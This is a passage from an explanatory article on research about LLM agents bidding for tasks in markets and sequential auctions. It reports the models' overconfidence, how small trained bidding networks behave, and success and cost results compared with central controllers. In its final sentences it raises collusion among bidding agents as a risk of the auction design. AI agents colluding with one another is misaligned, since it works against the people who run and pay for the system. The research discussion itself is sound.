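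Fradkin and Krishnan then showed each model a short summary of its past performance on other tasks, including its success rate and how far it had over- or underestimated itself. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. Average profits hardly changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The summary corrected the models' average confidence, but allocating tasks well also requires accurate estimates of which tasks each model can do.

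They also used bids to assign real work. On 50 tasks, a market of all six models solved 29, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 24 under the same conditions. In a second test, the same market solved only 23, compared with 27 when a single model assigned the tasks centrally and 28 when the market's bidders saw their past performance. The market's two runs differ by six tasks, more than most of the gaps between methods, so the experiment can't rank the methods. The market's lead over GPT-5.2 in the first test probably came from having several different models and being able to give a failed task to another one.

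### Leaving the bidding to a small trained program

If language models can't judge their own chances of success, a separate component can set their bids. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), the language models do the work, and a small neural network attached to each one learns from experience how much to bid. Each agent buys a partly finished task from the previous agent, carries out one step and sells the result to the next. The customer pays only for the finished product, and that payment reaches the earlier agents through the resale prices.

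For example, a French text might be translated into Spanish, then English, then Korean. In one simulation, going through Spanish is much cheaper than translating directly from French to English. If several agents can translate from English to Korean, they compete for the English text and push its price towards what the Korean version is worth. The agent that made the English text can then afford to pay well for the Spanish one.

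This chain breaks if only one agent can do a particular step. That agent has no competitors, so it learns to bid almost nothing. The agent before it earns less than its costs and leaves the market, which can leave a single buyer at an earlier step, and the collapse spreads backwards. This is an extreme case of a large buyer understating its demand. The market rule fails even though the agents behave as the theory of self-interested bidders predicts. Gemp and colleagues tried four learning methods. Two of them kept the market working with two competitors per step, and all four did with four competitors per step.

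In a test of searching several document collections and writing an answer, the market succeeded on 73.4% of tasks using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. A central controller using the same model succeeded on 48.4%, and one using the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro preview succeeded on 78.8%. The market cost about a tenth as much per task as the large controller and three times as much as the small one. But when the bidders used another learning method, the market succeeded on only 40.0% of tasks, fewer than the small controller.

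In two other tests, the differences in accuracy were smaller. On mathematics problems, the auction reached 74.8% accuracy and a central controller reached 72.6% at a similar cost. On questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the market and a controller with the same model tied at about 85%, but the market cost roughly eight times as much.

The market alone does not explain these gains. The bidders learned from many completed tasks, while the central controllers worked only from prompts. A controller trained on the same results might have done as well. In the tests with language models, a separate model also read the whole task at each step and scored how relevant each agent was, which is a central planner's job. Its fees made up nearly half of the market's cost in the document test and most of the cost on the questions that needed several paragraphs. Gemp and colleagues list this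 central model among the system's limitations and leave collusion to future work. Collusion is a particular risk in their design because a step may have only two bidders.
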